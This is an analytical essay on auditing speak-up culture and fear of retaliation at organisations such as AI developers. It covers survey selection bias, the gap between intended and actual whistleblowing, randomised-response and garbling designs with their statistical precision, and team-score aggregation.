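All these cases came to light because something went badly wrong. After a disaster, investigators and journalists look for warnings, and a survey full of frightened comments is an obvious thing to quote. The same survey from a refinery that had no disaster would probably never be made public. This creates a selection problem, because the cases people can study differ systematically from the rest.

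Suppose 1,000 companies survey their staff, and 10 of them have a serious failure in the following year.

| Survey result | Serious failure | No serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 8 | 198 |
| Good | 2 | 792 |

Of the 206 companies with a poor survey result, 8 (about 4 per cent) had a failure, compared with 0.25 per cent of the companies with good results. Studying only the 10 failures would make the survey look like a better predictor than it is, because 8 of them were at companies with poor results. An auditor with limited time would be right to start with the poor scorers, but would be wrong to predict a failure at any one of them.

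If 792 of the companies without a failure had poor results, instead of 198, the survey would not help the auditor identify which companies were at risk. Poor results would be equally common in both groups, at 80 per cent of the companies without a failure and 8 of the 10 with one. Investigating the 10 failures more thoroughly could not reveal this, because someone has to count the poor results at the other companies too.

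After the Texas City explosion, BP funded an independent panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, to examine all five of its American refineries. The panel's methods included a staff survey, interviews, site visits and document reviews, according to *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez et al., 2011). The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted, although the explosion had happened at only one. This was the panel's overall judgment, not a survey score, and it came after the disaster, but it shows that serious weaknesses can exist at several sites when only one has a catastrophe.

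Shrewsbury and Telford also scored higher on raising concerns than some other hospital trusts in its year. United Lincolnshire and Barking, Havering and Redbridge both did worse, so someone who knew only the scores would have worried more about those two.

Managers may also decide to run a survey because a workplace already seems dangerous. Texas City's manager commissioned the Telos survey because someone had just died there. If managers mostly order special surveys when they suspect trouble, it is less impressive when the surveys find it. A routine annual survey avoids this problem because it is run whether or not managers suspect trouble.

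Hindsight also affects how people read a survey. A long report on safety culture usually contains both good and bad findings, and the bad ones seem much more important after an accident. The newspaper's account of the Deepwater Horizon report emphasised fear of reprisals, while Transocean's summary emphasised strong management. Before the explosion, a reader would have had to choose between these interpretations without knowing the outcome.

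To find out how often surveys are right, researchers need to record the results for every organisation or team in advance and then follow all of them, not just those that later had disasters. The nuclear study did this when it compared 2010 scores with 2011 performance. Even then, a poor score with no failure afterwards is not necessarily a false alarm, because managers may have read the results and prevented an accident by shutting down a dangerous unit. To tell false alarms from prevented accidents, researchers would also need a record of what managers did after each poor score.

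## Do people who say they would speak up do so?

People who say they would speak up often don't. In two experiments, most people who only read about an unethical request said they would refuse or report it, but most who received the request went along with it. Answers to a survey question such as "Would you report a serious safety problem?" may therefore reflect how employees see themselves more than what they would do. Auditors can learn more by asking whether employees had a serious concern in the past year and what they did about it, although few will have had one.

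### What people predict and what they do

In a 2012 experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, an experimenter asked 149 Dutch university students to help recruit other students for a study of sensory deprivation, in which people are cut off from sight and sound. He made clear that the study could harm people and that he would hide this from them. The students could write an enthusiastic message for him, refuse, or report him to a research committee by leaving a form in a mailbox. Another 138 students read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

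| Response | Predicted by students who read about it | Chosen by students who faced it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the experimenter | 64.5% | 9.4% |

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, ran a similar experiment in Italy, with 100 students in each of six randomly assigned groups. This time the experimenter said that his career mattered more to him than a participant's safety. Of the students who read about this, 86 per cent said they would refuse to write the message, but only 21 per cent of those who met him refused.

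Participants were much more likely to refuse when others objected in front of them. When two students working for the researchers objected in the same room, 76 per cent of participants refused. When the experimenter only mentioned that others had refused, 26 per cent did, which was not significantly more than 21 per cent. A colleague who objects in a meeting may therefore encourage others more than a newsletter story about someone who spoke up.

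The gap at an AI developer could be larger or smaller. The students had only a few minutes to decide and were dealing with a stranger, while an engineer may have weeks to think but has a salary to lose. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo note that the question "What would you do?" may have hinted that something was wrong. A survey question about a "serious safety problem" gives the same hint.

### Evidence from employees

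Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. They found that the factors associated with intending to report wrongdoing differed from those associated with reporting it. According to Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, the differences involved gender, length of service and organisational climate. Women and longer-serving staff were more likely to have reported wrongdoing. But the studies of intentions and the studies of actions had different designs, which may explain some of the differences. Several factors also lacked data on both.

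Oelrich used a single questionnaire to compare intended and actual reporting among 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Those who had suspected a significant economic crime at their current company said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely").

The 935 people who answered about an imaginary case rated their likelihood of reporting it at 3.35 on average, between "undecided" and "rather likely". Of the 233 who answered about a real case, about 42 per cent had reported it. These employees were much less confident than the students that they would speak up, so the gap between prediction and action may be smaller in ordinary workplaces.

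Fear of retaliation was more strongly associated with real decisions about reporting than with hypothetical ones. Each extra point on a five-point fear scale was associated with a drop of 0.32 points in actual reporting, which Oelrich coded as 5 for yes and 1 for no, and 0.08 points in intended reporting. These figures exaggerate the difference because real decisions could only be scored at the two ends of the scale. Adjusted for the spread of the answers, the association is a little over twice as strong for real decisions. In one of Oelrich's stricter comparisons, the difference was not significant. People who kept quiet may also remember being more afraid than they were, because fear helps justify their silence.

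Chicago Booth Review's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a different error. The 150 people surveyed expected organisational factors to matter more to whistleblowing than they appear to, and were poor at predicting the importance of loyalty and concern for others. Across the studies, people misjudge what drives these decisions, but the influences they underestimate differ. An auditor should therefore be wary of a survey in which staff rank what would stop them from speaking up.

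### Why predictions go wrong

A hypothetical question makes the decision to speak up easier than it is at work. Respondents who are asked what they would do "if you saw a serious safety problem" can take it as given that the problem is real and serious. An engineer who notices a strange test result has to work out whether it is, because the result could come from a fault in the test or from something a colleague has already fixed.

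Doubts of this kind are common. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that protects the federal civil service from abuses such as retaliation, asked employees what would affect a decision to report wrongdoing. Its report *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) shows that 74 per cent would be concerned about whether they had enough proof, 58 per cent about whether the matter was serious enough, and 37 per cent about being suspended, demoted or fired. These answers were also predictions, however, and if Oelrich is right, fear will matter more when the decision is real.

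People fill in surveys calmly, with nobody waiting for an answer. Raising a concern at work may mean interrupting a meeting about the next day's release, in front of the director who promised it. An employee can therefore sincerely expect to speak up and then say nothing.

Some people keep quiet without feeling afraid at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used four studies to examine beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. They identified five:

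- Criticising a piece of work will offend the person responsible for it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage your career.

These beliefs helped explain silence beyond what other factors could. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that sometimes "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place".

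An employee with such beliefs could truthfully say they are not afraid of retaliation, yet never question the head of safety in front of the board. A survey could test for these beliefs directly, with items such as "I should be sure that a model is unsafe before I raise a concern about it". At an AI developer, agreement would be a bad sign, because employees who wait until they are sure may not speak up until after the model is released.

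### Answers that look good

Social desirability bias can widen the gap between answers and behaviour. Few people want to describe themselves as someone who would ignore a danger, and when their employer runs the survey, saying they would speak up is usually also the safe answer.

The bias affects reports of past behaviour as well as predictions. Surveys usually find higher election turnout than official figures show. Holbrook and Krosnick, in *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, found that fewer people in a telephone survey claimed to have voted when a list experiment let them answer secretly. If people falsely claim to have voted, some will also claim to have raised a concern when they only complained about it to colleagues.

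Employees who believe in the company or own its shares may also tick "agree" to protect it, despite their doubts. They might not think of this as lying, since they can tell themselves that the company is safe on the whole. In the MSPB's survey, 36 per cent of federal employees, most of whom had no shares to protect, said that possible harm to their organisation's reputation would affect a decision to report wrongdoing.

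Anonymity can't remove this motive, because it protects the respondent but leaves the company's score just as public. An auditor can weaken the motive by asking about specific events rather than for an overall judgment of the company, and by not telling staff that the company needs a particular score.

### Does anonymity make people more honest?

*Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies of college students. Complete anonymity sometimes increased reports of embarrassing attributes, but it consistently made answers less accurate. It also increased satisficing, which means giving answers just good enough to get through the questionnaire. The same three studies appear in Lelkes's thesis, *Essays in the measurement of public opinion* (2012).

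The likely explanation is that people take less care when nobody can hold them responsible for their answers. The magazine The Psychologist reports that Lelkes and colleagues were cautious about generalising, partly because students often fill in questionnaires only to meet course requirements. Employees who care about AI safety may take more care, but those who have received several other company surveys that month may not.

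Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, in *Size of LGBT population and magnitude of anti-gay sentiment*, found that people substantially underreported both LGBT identity and anti-gay views even under anonymous and very private conditions. An anonymous employee survey could similarly underestimate fear of retaliation at work, although that is a different subject.

An auditor could measure the effect of anonymity at a company by randomly giving half the staff an anonymous survey and half a confidential one, and truthfully telling each group which it has. If 350 people answered each version and about 70 per cent overall said they could raise a concern safely, a gap of about 7 percentage points between the versions would be statistically significant. If the anonymous answers were less favourable, the auditor should suspect that the confidential ones were too favourable. To check for carelessness, the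 auditor could also compare how often respondents in each group gave every item the same rating or contradicted themselves.

When the main danger is retaliation, anonymity is usually worth some loss of care. A short questionnaire should limit that loss.

### Asking what happened in the past year

Employees can answer questions about their experience without having to predict what they would do. The Merit Systems Protection Board has asked such questions since 1980, as it describes in *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) and its 2011 report. It asked employees whether they had personally observed illegal or wasteful activity in the past 12 months, and told them not to count rumours or newspaper stories. Those who said yes answered further questions about the most serious case.

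| Percentage of federal employees | 1980 | 1983 | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed illegal or wasteful activity | 45 | 25 | 18 | 11 |
| Of those who observed it, did not report it | 70 | 69 | 40 | 35 |
| Of those who reported it, were identified as the source | 76 | 59 | 53 | 43 |
| Of those identified, suffered retaliation or a threat of it | 20 | 23 | 37 | 36 |

The 1980 and 1983 figures are not directly comparable with the later ones, because they come from a smaller group of agencies and the MSPB later changed its question. In the early surveys, it asked whether employees had reported the activity to "any individual or group". In 1992 and 2010, it listed people they might have told, including friends, relatives and colleagues, so someone who told only their spouse could count as having reported. This change may explain some of the large apparent rise in federal employees'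 willingness to report between 1983 and 1992. In 2010, 33 per cent of those who had observed something told their immediate supervisor, and only 5 per cent told their agency's inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing.

Question wording may also explain part of the fall in observed wrongdoing between 1980 and 1983. In 1980 the MSPB asked about each of ten activities, such as stealing federal property, but in 1983 it began with a single yes-or-no question. A list can remind people of things they would otherwise forget. The MSPB thought the change probably had some influence but was unlikely to explain the whole fall.

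Similarly, some of the apparent rise in retaliation may be due to how the question was worded. In 1992, when the MSPB listed several possible effects of being identified, 19 per cent ticked actual retaliation and 12 per cent ticked a threat. When it asked directly about retaliation or threats, 37 per cent said yes. An auditor comparing one year with the next should therefore keep these questions the same, even if other parts of the survey change.

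The MSPB also asked all respondents how likely they would be to blow the whistle in hypothetical cases. In 2010, 62 per cent said they would be very or somewhat likely to blow the whistle on their supervisor, and 79 per cent on a contractor. These figures can't be compared directly with the 33 per cent who told their supervisor, because the supervisor may have been the wrongdoer or the case may have been minor. But an auditor who saw only the hypothetical answers would not have known that a third of those who observed wrongdoing had told nobody.

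In both 1980 and 1983, 53 per cent of those who did not report said they stayed silent because they believed nothing would be done. The share who cited fear of retaliation rose from 20 to 37 per cent. Stronger protection against retaliation alone would not have addressed the most common reason for silence.

### Questions for an AI developer

An AI developer could adapt this approach as follows:

1. "In the past 12 months, did you have a serious concern about the safety of a model, a test or a release, even if you were not sure you were right?" Give several examples.
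2. "Thinking of the most serious one, whom did you tell?" List managers, executives, each reporting channel, the board, outside bodies, colleagues, friends or family, and "nobody".
3. "Did anyone with influence over your job know that the concern came from you?"
4. "What happened to the concern?" Include "I never heard".
5. "What happened to you?" List specific harms, such as a worse rating, removal from a project or exclusion from meetings, as well as thanks and "nothing".
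6. For those who told nobody with the power to act: "Why not?" Include doubts about the evidence, a belief that nothing would change, fear, and a wish to protect a colleague or the company.

The first question covers uncertain concerns because the MSPB's phrase "illegal or wasteful activities" would exclude an engineer who only suspects that a test is inadequate. In 2010, only about 5 per cent of the most serious cases that federal employees described involved a danger to public health or safety, so the MSPB's reporting rates may be a poor guide to how often people raise safety concerns.

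People who kept quiet may still be embarrassed to admit it. Some will decide that the concern was not serious after all and answer "no" to the first question. A short introduction such as "People often have good reasons for not raising a concern" could make silence easier to admit. Employees who answer "no" should receive about as many other questions as those who answer "yes", so that nobody can shorten the survey by denying a concern and colleagues nearby can't tell who reported one.

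### Few people reach the last question

When a survey asks about experience, each question leaves fewer people to answer the next. More than 40,000 people took part in the MSPB's 2010 survey, but only about 400 said they had experienced retaliation or a threat of it. Percentages based on those 400 had a margin of error of about 5 points.

A single company's survey would produce much smaller numbers. Suppose 600 of a developer's 1,000 staff respond, and the 2010 rates apply. About 67 would have had a concern, 43 would have told someone, 18 would have been identified, and 7 of those 18 would have suffered retaliation or a threat. That is 39 per cent, but with so few people the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 61 per cent. The auditor should report the numbers of people instead of a precise-looking percentage, and should not conclude that retaliation has fallen if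 the next survey finds five cases.

Combining several years of results would help if the questions stay the same, but it would make an improvement in the latest year harder to see. Another option is to ask everyone whether they have seen retaliation against a colleague. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *2021 Merit Principles Survey* asked whether an official in the respondent's work unit had, in the past two years, taken or threatened action against an employee for disclosing wrongdoing. Far more people can answer this question, and they can describe what happened to colleagues who never received the survey because they had been dismissed. But 30 witnesses may all be describing the same dismissal, so the auditor can't treat the number of witnesses as the number of cases.

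## Can a survey measure fear of retaliation without exposing those who feel it?

Yes, a survey can do this if chance partly determines what it records. Three survey designs use chance to hide what each person thinks or has experienced while still letting an analyst estimate how many people are afraid, but the estimates are less precise. One of the designs, the list experiment, is so imprecise that a company with a few hundred staff would learn almost nothing from it. Another, hard garbling, is more practical, and it increased reports of harassment in a large field experiment.

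An anonymous survey also protects people, but a frightened engineer may not believe it is anonymous and usually can't check. These designs don't rely on anonymity in the same way, because even records leaked with names attached would not usually prove that any particular person was afraid.

### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. To use it to measure fear of retaliation, an auditor could have each respondent privately draw one of four cards. Three cards read "I fear I would be punished for raising a safety concern", and the fourth reads "I do not fear I would be punished for raising a safety concern". The respondent answers "true" or "false" without showing anyone the card. An answer of "true" could therefore come from someone who fears punishment and drew one of the first three cards, or from someone who doesn't and drew the fourth.

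If *T* is the true share of staff who are afraid and *p* is the chance of drawing the direct statement, the expected share of "yes" answers is

*L* = *pT* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*)

The analyst knows *p* and can count the "yes" answers, so the true share is

*T* = (*L* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

Suppose 60 of 300 respondents are afraid, which is 20 per cent. With *p* = 0.75, about 45 of those 60 will say "yes", and so will about 60 of the other 240. That makes about 105 "yes" answers, or 35 per cent, and the formula gives (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 20 per cent. Only about 45 of the 105 people who said "yes" are afraid, so a leaked "yes" would be weak evidence that the person who gave it is afraid.

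Randomized response has several variants. In forced response, a die roll or similar device determines who must say "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth, and everyone else answers honestly. In the crosswise model, respondents consider a sensitive question together with a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and say only whether their two answers are the same. It uses the same formula as Warner's design.

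### List experiments

In a list experiment, the analyst randomly divides staff into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than two years" and "I cycle to work", and says how many are true but not which ones. The other group sees the same four statements plus "I fear I would be punished for raising a safety concern". The estimate is the difference between the groups' average counts:

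*T* = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If the averages are 2.2 and 2.0, about 20 per cent of staff are afraid.

An answer of "three" reveals very little, but anyone who answers "five" has admitted to everything on the list, so the harmless statements should be ones that hardly anyone would find all true. The method also relies on people counting the harmless statements the same way when a sensitive one is included.

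### Hard garbling

Hard garbling is the simplest for respondents, who answer an ordinary yes-or-no question. The software records every "yes" correctly but changes each "no" to a "yes" with a known chance, *q*. The expected share of recorded "yes" answers is *T* + (1 − *T*)*q*, so

*T* = (*L* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Suppose 60 of 300 people say they are afraid and *q* is 0.2. The software will change about 48 of the 240 "no" answers to "yes", for a total of about 108 recorded "yes" answers, or 36 per cent. The formula gives (0.36 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 20 per cent. Of the 108 people with a recorded "yes", 60 gave that answer and 48 answered "no" but had their answer changed.

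The protection is weaker if a manager already suspects someone. If a manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular engineer is afraid, seeing a recorded "yes" raises that to 83 per cent. Asking several related questions also weakens the protection. If the software garbles three answers separately, someone who said "no" to all three has less than a 1 per cent chance of three recorded "yes" answers. An auditor should therefore garble the answers to only one or two questions.

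### How many staff does each design need?

The standard error is a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. About 95 per cent of estimates fall within two standard errors. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, give a general formula that covers direct questions, Warner's design and garbling. With *n* respondents, the standard error is

√(*L*(1 − *L*) / *n*) / (*b* − *a*)

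where *b* is the chance that a true "yes" becomes a recorded "yes", and *a* is the chance that a true "no" does. The gap between *b* and *a* is 1 for a direct question, 0.8 for garbling with *q* = 0.2, and 0.5 for Warner's design with *p* = 0.75. The smaller the gap, the larger the error.

A list experiment needs a different formula, because its answers are counts. If *v* is the variance of the count in the group without the sensitive statement, and that statement is unrelated to the others, the standard error is

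√((2*v* + *T*(1 − *T*)) / (*n* / 2))

Four unrelated statements that are each true of half the staff give a variance of 1.

The table assumes that 20 per cent of staff are afraid and that everyone follows the instructions. All figures are in percentage points.

| Design | Standard error, 300 respondents | Standard error, 3,000 respondents | Smallest significant change between two surveys of 300 | Smallest significant change between two surveys of 3,000 |
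|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2.3 | 0.7 | 6 | 2 |
| Hard garbling (*q* = 0.2) | 3.5 | 1.1 | 10 | 3 |
| Warner's design (*p* = 0.75) | 5.5 | 1.7 | 15 | 5 |
| List experiment (two equal groups) | 12 | 3.8 | 33 | 11 |

With 300 respondents, a list experiment could easily give any result from −4 to 44 per cent. Choosing harmless statements with a variance of 0.5 would help, but the standard error would still be almost 9 points. Warner's design could distinguish a company where 10 per cent are afraid from one where 40 per cent are, but it would miss most year-to-year changes. Garbling could detect a large change. With 3,000 respondents, even the list experiment could give a rough overall figure, but it would be little use for comparing departments.

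*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes blocked garbling, which makes the survey's estimate more precise. The software marks exactly 60 of the 300 questionnaires in advance and records a "yes" on those whatever the respondent says. If it changed each "no" independently, it might change 42 answers in one survey and 54 in another, and the analyst wouldn't know how many. Blocked garbling reduces the standard error in the example from 3.5 to 2.6 points.

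Blocking matters most for rare events such as actual retaliation. In the previous section's hypothetical survey, 7 of 600 respondents had suffered retaliation or a threat of it. The noise from independent garbling could move the estimate by about 24 people in either direction, which would make the 7 impossible to detect. Blocked garbling would reduce that movement to about 3.

However, blocking protects people less if the records leak. Suppose a manager knows that the software marked two questionnaires in a team of ten, and sees three recorded "yes" answers. At least one must be genuine, whereas with independent garbling all three could be due to chance.

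### Will frightened people follow the instructions?

Randomised response works only if people say "yes" when the cards or dice require it. Someone who isn't afraid may not want a "yes" beside their name and can say "no" instead, because nobody else knows what they drew or rolled. If enough people do this, most of the remaining "yes" answers will come from people who are afraid. A "yes" is then a strong sign of fear, so people who are afraid also have a reason to say "no".

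*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) analyses this problem mathematically and tests it in the laboratory. Its theory predicts that randomised response will do no better than a direct question when people fear retaliation. Garbling should do better because the software still records some "yes" answers even if every respondent says "no".

In the laboratory, garbling did produce more informative answers than direct questions, but randomised response also worked much better than the theory predicted. In further experiments, people's behaviour moved towards the prediction when they could learn from what had happened to others. Employees who take the same survey every year can learn from one another, so randomised response might work the first time a company uses it and less well after that. Chassang and Zehnder also found that false accusations caused a small but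 lasting bias in their estimates of how much a survey design helped.

Garbling avoids the problem of respondents disobeying instructions, but it requires more trust than randomised response, where respondents control the noise themselves. With garbling, they give a true answer to a person or a computer and have to believe that the system will garble it as promised. Boudreau and colleagues therefore accept that randomised response may be preferable for a one-off survey by an organisation that respondents don't know. An auditor who returns every year has more opportunity to earn their trust.

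### The garment-factory experiment

Boudreau and colleagues tested garbling at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The company's senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a university research institute telephoned workers outside working hours, after asking them to choose a time when they could talk in private. They surveyed 2,245 workers from 112 teams, 63 per cent of those they tried to contact. They could not reach most of the others.

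The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to garbling, in which a "no" had a 20 per cent chance of being recorded as a "yes". They also tested whether workers answered more honestly when interviewers spent extra time building rapport or did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. They used nine combinations of these methods.

Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each type, the interviewer read out a list of examples, and the worker said "yes" if any had happened, without saying which. This gave workers a little extra protection, and any survey could do the same.

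| Type of harassment | Reported with the standard direct survey | Increase from garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

Garbling increased reports of threats by 45 per cent, physical harassment by 290 per cent and sexual harassment by 271 per cent. The harassment increases are so large partly because few workers reported it when asked directly. Neither building rapport nor leaving out the team questions had a clear effect. Garbling increased reports of threats by 12 percentage points among men and 3 among women.

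The results also suggest that most workers who experienced sexual harassment did not report it through the company's internal channels. Among workers who reported sexual harassment when asked directly, 68 per cent said they had used an internal channel, so the company would have heard from about 1.9 per cent of its workers. The garbled answers put the share who had experienced sexual harassment at 7.7 per cent.

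Garbled answers can also show how problems are spread across teams. In the groups with garbling and team details, 40 per cent of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8 per cent of those teams had a second. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a company that waits for two complaints before acting will miss most cases. That seems right, but the 8 per cent probably exaggerates how isolated victims are, because it comes from about seven respondents per team and the average team had 53 members.

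### What caused the increase?

The garbling script explained garbling, but it also told workers that the system was set up to make reporting an issue safe. Some workers may have responded to this reassurance rather than to the random noise.

Boudreau and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation. Right after the harassment questions, they asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. If the script had made people more trusting, the garbling group should have reported more obstruction too, but the two groups gave similar answers. They acknowledge that they can't settle the question.

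Confusion could also explain the increase in reports. About 9 per cent of the garbling group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but garbling still increased each type of report by almost 4 points when the researchers treated all of these people as having answered "no".

The most difficult problem is that nobody had an independent record of who had been harassed, so false reports could also explain the rise. Reports of physical harassment would have risen by about 4 points if 4 per cent of workers who had not been harassed said "yes" because they felt it was harmless. Boudreau and colleagues think this unlikely because of the stigma attached to harassment. They also checked whether ambitious workers might be trying to damage their supervisors, but the effects were not consistently larger among workers with enough schooling for promotion.

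A larger trial addresses several of these doubts. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned survey of 5,377 workers that would compare a 20 per cent chance of changing a "no" to a "yes" with a 1 per cent chance. The reassurances in the scripts would be as similar as possible. If workers respond to the actual amount of protection, the higher rate should produce more reports. If both rates work equally well, workers may value even slight deniability, or may not understand the probabilities.

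The trial also includes a question about whether anyone has died in an accident at the factory. The researchers can compare the answers with newspaper reports to check whether garbling leads people to report things that didn't happen. According to the plan, the team had already repeated the main result in a community survey and a pilot. Boudreau's (2026) registry entry for the trial lists no results, but it was last updated in January 2026, before the fieldwork was due to finish.

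### More reports can mean more mistakes

Researchers often assume that when a special design produces more admissions than a direct question, the extra admissions are true. Höglinger and Jann tested this with about 6,500 online workers in the United States, who could cheat in a dice game for a $2 bonus.

In one version of the game, participants privately predicted the result of a roll and then said whether they had been right. One in six should have been right by chance, so the researchers could estimate how many had lied. In the other version, participants had to roll a six, and the software recorded each roll, so the researchers knew who had cheated. The survey then asked participants, either directly or through one of three forms of randomised response, whether they had reported the result honestly.

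About 25 per cent of players cheated in the prediction game, but only 10 per cent of the cheats admitted it when asked directly. The forced-response method did no better. Another version, in which chance decides whether a person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one, raised the figure to 15 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. The crosswise model got admissions from almost 30 per cent of the cheats, but it also wrongly counted about 11 per cent of honest players as cheats.

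These mistakes mattered even more in the other game, where only about 5 per cent cheated. The direct question gave an accurate estimate, while the crosswise model overestimated cheating by about 8 points. Forced response gave an estimate slightly below zero, which can happen when people who should say "yes" refuse.

Random answers could produce this pattern. Suppose 5 per cent of staff are afraid, but a fifth of respondents misunderstand the crosswise instructions and answer at random. The estimate for that group will be 50 per cent, which raises the overall estimate to 14 per cent. An auditor might then report that fear was nearly three times as common as it was. Random answers would distort a direct question in the same way, but fewer people misunderstand a direct question.

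Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) defends the crosswise model against the charge that random answers explain its higher estimates. *Non-Compliance with Indirect Questioning Techniques* (Krause and Wahl, 2022) says recent evaluations suggest that people disobey the instructions more often than older studies implied. Höglinger and Jann describe an earlier meta-analysis, mostly of face-to-face and paper surveys, in which randomised response gave more valid results than direct questions on average, but with very mixed results. Newer online studies have been less encouraging, which matters because an AI developer would almost certainly run its survey online.

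Höglinger and Jann did not test hard garbling, so none of this is direct evidence against it. Respondents to a garbled question don't have to follow complicated instructions, so they have fewer chances to make a mistake. But the factory experiment also relied on the assumption that a method producing more reports is more accurate, and an error rate well below the 11 per cent in the dice game would be enough to explain its results for physical and sexual harassment.

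### When is the extra noise worth it?

These designs are worth using only if direct answers are badly biased. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) combined three decades of list experiments and compared their results with answers to direct questions. The bias was typically smaller than 10 percentage points. It was close to zero on some subjects, such as prejudice, but people did overstate their support for authoritarian governments.

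The studies mostly concerned politics and social attitudes, so the bias in questions about an employer could be larger. The comparison also depends on the list experiments being accurate. If frightened people gave false counts too, the true bias would be larger than it appears.

Blair and colleagues argue that the bias arises only when four things are true. Applied to an engineer who fears their director, they are:

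- The engineer has the director in mind while answering.
- The engineer thinks the director could find out or guess the answer.
- The engineer thinks the director wants a particular answer.
- The engineer expects to suffer for giving a different one.

Social desirability bias can meet the same conditions, since people may want to impress an interviewer or even themselves. When staff fear retaliation, the auditor has most control over the second condition. Garbling may be unnecessary if the answers are collected outside the company and the survey leaves out unnecessary personal questions. The auditor could check whether these steps are enough by asking staff in interviews who they think will see their answers.

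The right choice depends on the size of the bias and the number of respondents. Suppose 20 per cent of staff are afraid, but only 10 per cent admit it when asked directly. Even if a list experiment removed that bias completely, it would need more than about 420 respondents to have a smaller total error than the direct question. If 15 per cent admitted it, the list experiment would need about 1,700. The equivalent numbers for garbling are about 30 and 90. Garbling is a reasonable option for a developer with a few hundred staff, provided the staff trust it, while a list experiment makes sense only for a large developer that expects serious bias.

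### Trying garbling at an AI developer

The factory experiment is the closest of these studies to a survey about retaliation, but it measured harassment by supervisors, not punishment for raising a concern. An AI developer that used garbling would be trying something new, so it should test the method first.

The auditor could ask staff, "Do you fear that you would be punished for raising a serious safety concern?", with a random half getting a direct version of the question and the other half a garbled version. If 300 people answered each version, a gap of about 8 percentage points would be statistically significant, or about 6 with blocked garbling. Both versions should make the same promises about confidentiality, so that any gap is more likely to come from the garbling.

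Each version should also include a question with a known answer, like the one about fatal accidents. The auditor could ask whether the company closed its main office for a week in the past year, knowing that it did not. If the garbled estimate is clearly above zero, some people are misreading the question or answering carelessly, and the auditor should distrust the estimate of fear too.

Staff at an AI developer should find the probabilities easier to understand than garment workers with an average of less than seven years of schooling do, but they may be more suspicious of the software. The auditor could publish the code and let people submit practice answers to see how often a "no" becomes a "yes". This would not prove that the live survey runs the same code, so the auditor's independence would still matter.

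The invitation should also explain that, with *q* = 0.2, the records will wrongly show a fifth of the people who answer "no" as saying they are afraid. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that garbling made workers less willing to take part or worse off afterwards, but some employees may object to a system that can record a complaint they never made under their name. The larger trial asks workers which design they would prefer, and an auditor could do the same.

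Garbling would not replace the previous section's questions about people's experience. The factory researchers couldn't ask workers in the garbling group whether they had reported the harassment, because asking only those who had said "yes" would have revealed their answers. An auditor who used garbling would have the same difficulty asking frightened employees what they had seen, whom they had told and what happened next.

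A garbled result is also too uncertain to justify punishing a particular manager. Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as training or a more thorough annual review. If the survey suggests that fear is common in one large department, the auditor could hold more interviews there, choosing people at random. If the auditor chose only people with a recorded "yes", colleagues could work out from the invitations who they were.

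## How do individual answers become a team score?

A team's score is usually the average of its members' answers. The average describes the team well if the members largely agree, but if they don't, it can hide the fact that some of them are frightened. An auditor should therefore also look at the spread of the answers.

Suppose two teams of eight rate the statement "I could tell my manager that our own work is unsafe without harming my position here" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

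| | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.75 |
| Team B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 3.75 |

Team A is mildly positive. In Team B, five people are fully confident and two strongly expect to suffer for speaking up. Nobody in Team B chose 4, the answer closest to the team's average.

### When does an average describe a team?

Edmondson defines psychological safety as a belief that a team's members share about how safe the team is. If members do share one, each person's answer is a slightly inaccurate measure of that belief, and averaging the answers cancels out some of the inaccuracy. Nijstad, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Aggregation in Team Research*, call this kind of shared belief a reflective construct, because the answers reflect something that exists at the team level. The average is valid only if members agree closely enough. If they don't, either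 the measurement is poor or the team has no shared belief to measure.

Some properties of a team don't require agreement among its members. A team has an age range even though its members' ages differ. Nijstad and colleagues call such a property a formative construct because the researcher forms it from facts about individuals. The number of team members who are afraid to report a danger is also a formative construct, and it is often closer to what an auditor wants to know, since a frightened person may be the only one who saw the problem.

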